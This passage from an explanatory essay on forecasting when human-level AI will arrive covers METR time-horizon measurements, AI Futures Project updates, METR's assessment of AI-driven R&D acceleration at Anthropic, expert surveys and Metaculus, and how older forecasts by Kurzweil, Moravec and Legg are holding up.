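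Alexander had considered this explanation but came to doubt it. Cotra knew of only one recent study that measured algorithmic progress in the form she needed, so she had little freedom to choose a convenient number. She assumed slower progress than the study had found, but she gave her reasons and told readers they might prefer to adjust the rate in the other direction.

Kokotajlo took up that invitation, replacing the values in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own, and later recalled getting a median of about 2030. He mainly lowered the compute requirement, which he thought Cotra had set far too high. Yudkowsky replied that if the same model could give either 2030 or 2050, the forecaster's intuition must be determining the date. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuition, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

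## 2022 to 2026: forecasts from measured ability, and old dates falling due

Cotra based her forecast on the brain partly because the AI systems of 2020 could do so little of people's work that there was hardly a trend to extend. Within a few years, AI systems were writing software that would have taken a programmer hours. Forecasters began measuring how much work the systems could do and extending that trend, and many stopped estimating the brain's speed.

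### The length of a task

The most influential of these measures comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. Its researchers record how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to an AI system. The systems usually succeed at tasks that take people minutes and fail at tasks that take them days. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

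chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, b sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and h is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. METR calls h the 50 percent time horizon. It refers to how long the tasks take people, and the AI system may finish them much faster.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two figures put b at about 0.58. On the same curve, the model would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. That is probably too pessimistic, since the curve shouldn't be trusted so far from the tasks used to fit it. Still, the 50 percent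 figure is little help to an employer who needs reliable work.

The measure also becomes less certain as AI systems improve, because METR has few very long tasks. The upper end of its uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. In May 2026 METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable with its current tasks. It had just estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so the best systems had already reached that limit.

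METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, which is slightly more than threefold growth a year. Growth then sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 (Greenblatt, 2025). After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year. Its author took this as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be about three years away, but expected growth to slow once reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, made up a sizeable share of computing spending, because developers could then no longer expand it so quickly.

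### From task lengths to a date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people at everything. Its members have since published regular forecasts, which for much of 2026 concerned the "automated coder", an AI system so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

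A forecaster who uses METR's measure to predict when the automated coder will arrive has to decide what time horizon such a system would need. Kokotajlo at first required an 80 percent horizon of three years. In April 2026 he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). He also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

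If a year means 2,000 working hours, Opus 4.5's 27-minute horizon needs 12.1 doublings (log2(120,000 / 27)) to reach one year under the new settings. At four months each, that gives late 2029. Under the old settings, the horizon would need 13.7 doublings of 5.5 months, which gives early 2032. The change in doubling time accounts for three-quarters of the difference. Doubling time also mattered most in the hardware forecasts. Kokotajlo's own median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His dates were earlier than these because his model lets progress accelerate.

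The group knew the method was weak. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon did. People also disagreed about how much the growth would accelerate, which could change the date enormously. The group preferred to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An engineer who works 1.5 times as fast with AI has gained 0.5. The forecaster assumes that this gain doubles at regular intervals. After four doublings, the gain is 8 and the engineer works nine times as fast.

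This is closer to what forecasters want to measure than test problems are, but engineers may misjudge how much faster they work. A forecaster must still decide what speed would make the engineers unnecessary, just as Moravec had to decide how many operations per second would match a brain.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI companies hold the best data on how much AI speeds up research, and outsiders rarely see it. From August to October 2026, Anthropic let a METR team examine its internal figures and interview about fifteen of its staff. METR published the result as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

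METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR based this partly on an index that combines scores on many tests into one number. Anthropic's scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

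Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

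METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If they were right, a twelvefold gain in productivity had only doubled the pace of progress. Either they overestimated the gain, or something else, such as the computing power available for experiments, held the research back.

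METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next year. But it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as more data came in, and was not confident in its answer, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify but argued that the details could help competitors go faster. METR took no payment, but it depends on Anthropic for access. METR's own team disagreed on some points, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The estimate is still better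 evidence than a company's own account of itself, but it is a few people's judgement of data that almost nobody else has seen.

### A superhuman researcher in 2027

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. At roughly that point, a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

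They first converted METR's doubling into a speedup caused by AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Their existing model simulates many possible futures, and they kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In these futures the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May gave a later date, because in most of the futures that reached 1.7, the speedup had been growing faster than a rise from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November.

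In Kokotajlo's version of the model, a speedup that large had less than a 4 percent chance before METR's report. The February date therefore comes from a small, unusual part of a model that had just failed a test. The group acknowledged the failure but could not settle on an explanation.

They also tried simpler methods. One extended the recent improvement in AI systems' research taste, or skill at choosing which experiments to run, and gave mid-2027. Another extended a graph from Anthropic showing how much of its research AI had automated, and gave late 2027. A third used staff members' reports of their own productivity and gave mid-2028. These results agree fairly well, but most of the evidence comes from a single company over about a year. If Anthropic is unusual, or its staff exaggerate, several of the methods will be wrong at once.

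The forecast would change considerably if the lower end of METR's range were right. Anthropic would then be improving only 1.3 times as fast as before, and AI's share of the speedup would be 1.3^0.8, or about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues had assumed the same figure for May, so there would be little sign of acceleration since then. Mowshowitz thought the group was right to move its dates earlier, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he still put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50 percent.

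### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers give much later dates, though these have also moved. In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues asked researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reanalysed the answers and found a 50 percent chance of this by 2058. Their own 2019 survey of 296 researchers gave 2060 as the date when machines would collectively do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

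The 2019 definition looks easier to meet, since it leaves out a tenth of all tasks and has no cost condition, yet it produced a slightly later date. Zhang's team also put the 2016 question to 49 people who had answered it before, and their date moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change could have been chance. Over the same period, forecasts for particular achievements moved much earlier, even though researchers did not expect human-level AI any sooner. In 2016 they expected AI to write a New York Times bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 they expected it by 2034.

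The wording of the question mattered even more. The researchers asked some people for the year by which human-level AI was 50 percent likely, and others how likely it was within 10, 20 or 50 years. The first wording produced waits 57 percent shorter, so someone whose answers implied a 50-year wait under the second might have given about 21 years under the first.

AI Impacts' 2022 survey again gave a median of 2060 for machines that outperform people at every task. A year later the median was 2047. The expected wait fell from 38 years to 24, or 37 percent. Zhang and colleagues got a larger change by rewording the question, but AI Impacts used the same mixture of wordings in both years, so its change is probably real. The date for the full automation of labour also came forward, from 2164 to 2116, according to Sarma and colleagues. AI Impacts' latest survey, published in September 2026, gives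 2042.

The median researcher's forecast for human-level AI has therefore moved 18 years earlier in the four years since 2022. A forecaster who learns nothing new should not expect to revise a date in any particular direction, so repeated changes to earlier dates suggest that researchers had been underestimating progress. These changes don't show that 2042 is still too late, because researchers may already have corrected the error.

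### Panels and open forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in the spring of 2026. Their median date for AGI was 2050, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), which defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, gave 2047.

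Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree it had. AGI therefore becomes more likely than not when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent (50 / 80), which happens after 2050. Comparing 2050 directly with other forecasts makes the panel look slightly more optimistic than it was.

In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post predictions, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI. The second question requires a system that can also control a robot and pass a two-hour Turing test, in which it has to convince a questioner that it is human. Roughly 1,900 people had answered the second question. They chose to take part, like the people who volunteered predictions in AI Impacts' older collection, so they may expect AI sooner than most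 people do.

The panel's date is about eighteen years later than the Metaculus date, partly because the definitions differ. A system could meet all of Metaculus' requirements and still be worse than a good lawyer or accountant. However, Sarma and colleagues found that people in the same organisations, looking at the same data, often disagree widely even after they agree on what they are forecasting.

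### Short-range forecasts

Nobody can yet score the forecasts of human-level AI, but some of the same groups have also forecast nearer events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists predicted, among other things, how well AI would do on several tests. The institute later checked the accuracy of near-term predictions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

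Superforecasters and AI specialists had both expected much slower progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. The superforecasters' median date for that was 2035, and the specialists' was 2030. Across four AI tests, the superforecasters had on average given the actual results about a 10 percent chance, and the specialists about 25 percent.

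This is a reason to be cautious about the later dates in the surveys, though four tests are a small sample and developers work hard to raise their models' scores on well-known tests. A forecaster could underestimate AI's exam results and still be right about when it will be able to do a whole job.

The AI Futures Project erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's first year with what happened. Progress on measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July 2026, more data had raised this estimate to about 75 percent. They judged most of their other predictions to be on schedule.

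They graded themselves, as Kurzweil had. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75 percent at the start, but they chose to average over categories and reported the lower score. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, a three-year scenario would take more than a year and a half longer.

Greenblatt had also seriously considered the possibility of very fast progress in 2025. He thought AI might reach an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5, the best model then available, managed less than four hours. By late 2026, his forecast for that year was too low. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, below the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's assessment. They estimated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, though most measurable progress had been behind it.

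### Is it near, or already here?

By 2026, some people who had made careful, moderate forecasts were alarmed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. In 2020 her median forecast for transformative AI was 2052. Paul Christiano, by then on OpenAI's board, saw a reasonable chance that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people within six months.

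Their alarm is worth taking seriously because they know the evidence well. But Mother Jones points out that the circle is small (Cotra and Christiano are married) and that even most of its members expect the greatest dangers in a few years rather than a few months. Several of these forecasts are also reactions to the same METR report, so they aren't independent warnings.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argued that AI was progressing more slowly than forecast. He compared forecasts with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work, where the tasks it could complete were far shorter than METR's tests suggest. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 percent success grew much more slowly than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend implied. Naam thought tests favour tidy problems because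 a computer has to mark the answers, whereas real research is messy.

Naam and METR could both be right, because METR estimated how fast AI was improving at well-specified tasks, while Naam looked at work where the goal is often unclear. They also studied different companies, since Anthropic had not published data as detailed as OpenAI's. If work with unclear goals remains much harder for AI, rapid gains on tests could continue for years before a company could do without its researchers.

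When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a few people thought human-level AI had arrived. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of such claims, disagreed, as the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported that month. METR's findings at Anthropic support him for now. Human researchers still directed the work there, and according to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own. By a weaker definition, such as outscoring the average person on most written exams, human-level AI had existed for some time.

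### The old dates for 2028 to 2030

While the experts' dates moved closer, the dates in some much older forecasts were approaching. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote on his blog at the end of 2011 that he was leaving his forecast for human-level AI unchanged. The average of his distribution was 2028, and the single most likely year was 2025. The average was later because the distribution included dates far in the future but none in the past. By most definitions, human-level AI had not arrived by the end of 2025. That alone does little to discredit Legg, because he had never said it would probably arrive by then.

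Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 has a formal test. In 2002 he made a $20,000 bet with Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Under the rules on the Long Now Foundation's site Long Bets, three judges each question the computer and three people, spending two hours with each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must also rank it as at least as human as two of the three people.

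The bet's test is much harder than fooling someone for a few minutes, which chatbots could already do. But it still tests imitation, so a computer could fail because it knew too much or answered too well, or pass without being able to run a laboratory. If Kurzweil wins, he will have been right about conversation, but people could still dispute whether machines had reached human-level intelligence.

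Moravec's date of 2030 was for hardware, and graphics cards have already reached the speeds he gave. His forecasts for human-level machines range from about 2028 to 2048, depending on the book or article.

| Forecast | What it dates | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Robots with human intelligence | 2028 to 2038 |
| Moravec, 1998 | A brain-speed home computer | Before 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level intelligence | 2029 |
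| Legg, 2011 | Human-level AI | 2028 on average |
| AI researchers, 2016 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2058 |
| AI researchers, 2019 | Machines better at over 90% of paid tasks | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2026 | Human-level AI | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
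| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI | 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The median researcher's date was 31 years later than Kurzweil's in 2022 and 13 years later in 2026. Kurzweil has kept his date since 1999, so the gap narrowed because the researchers moved theirs. Their growing agreement with his forecast does not mean that it has come true.

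### Right reason or luck?

If human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the year, although the cheap hardware he based his forecast on has not appeared. He expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a thousand brains by then, or 2 × 10^19 operations per second. That speed takes 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would have cost about $500 million new. The two largest AI data centres together have about a hundred times as many chips.

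He would have overestimated how fast computing gets cheaper and underestimated how much companies would spend on it, and the two errors would have roughly cancelled out. The median date in AI Impacts' collection of old predictions was 2030, so if AI arrives around then, many other forecasters will also have been close, including some who gave no reasons.

Moravec and Kurzweil's general idea, that slow computers were holding AI back, has held up better than their numbers. Later researchers got much more out of neural networks by using far more computing power. A forecaster who accepted the idea in 1999 would have had good reason to expect large advances in the following decades, but no good reason to choose 2029 over 2045.

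Legg's reasoning was closer to what happened. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Kurzweil's 1999 book had helped persuade him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially, making learning programs more and more valuable. His forecast depended less on the price of a brain-equivalent machine, so the slow fall in the price of computing weakened it less.

Moravec expected robots to master seeing and moving before abstract reasoning. Instead, AI systems earned gold-medal scores in mathematics while general-purpose household robots were still rare. If machines match people by 2038, they will have gained these abilities in almost the opposite order to the one he expected.

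The recent acceleration also fits the old hardware argument poorly. METR attributed most of it to AI's help with research and none to faster growth in training compute. Kurzweil expected machines to help design better machines, but he presented that as a reason computing speed would grow faster.
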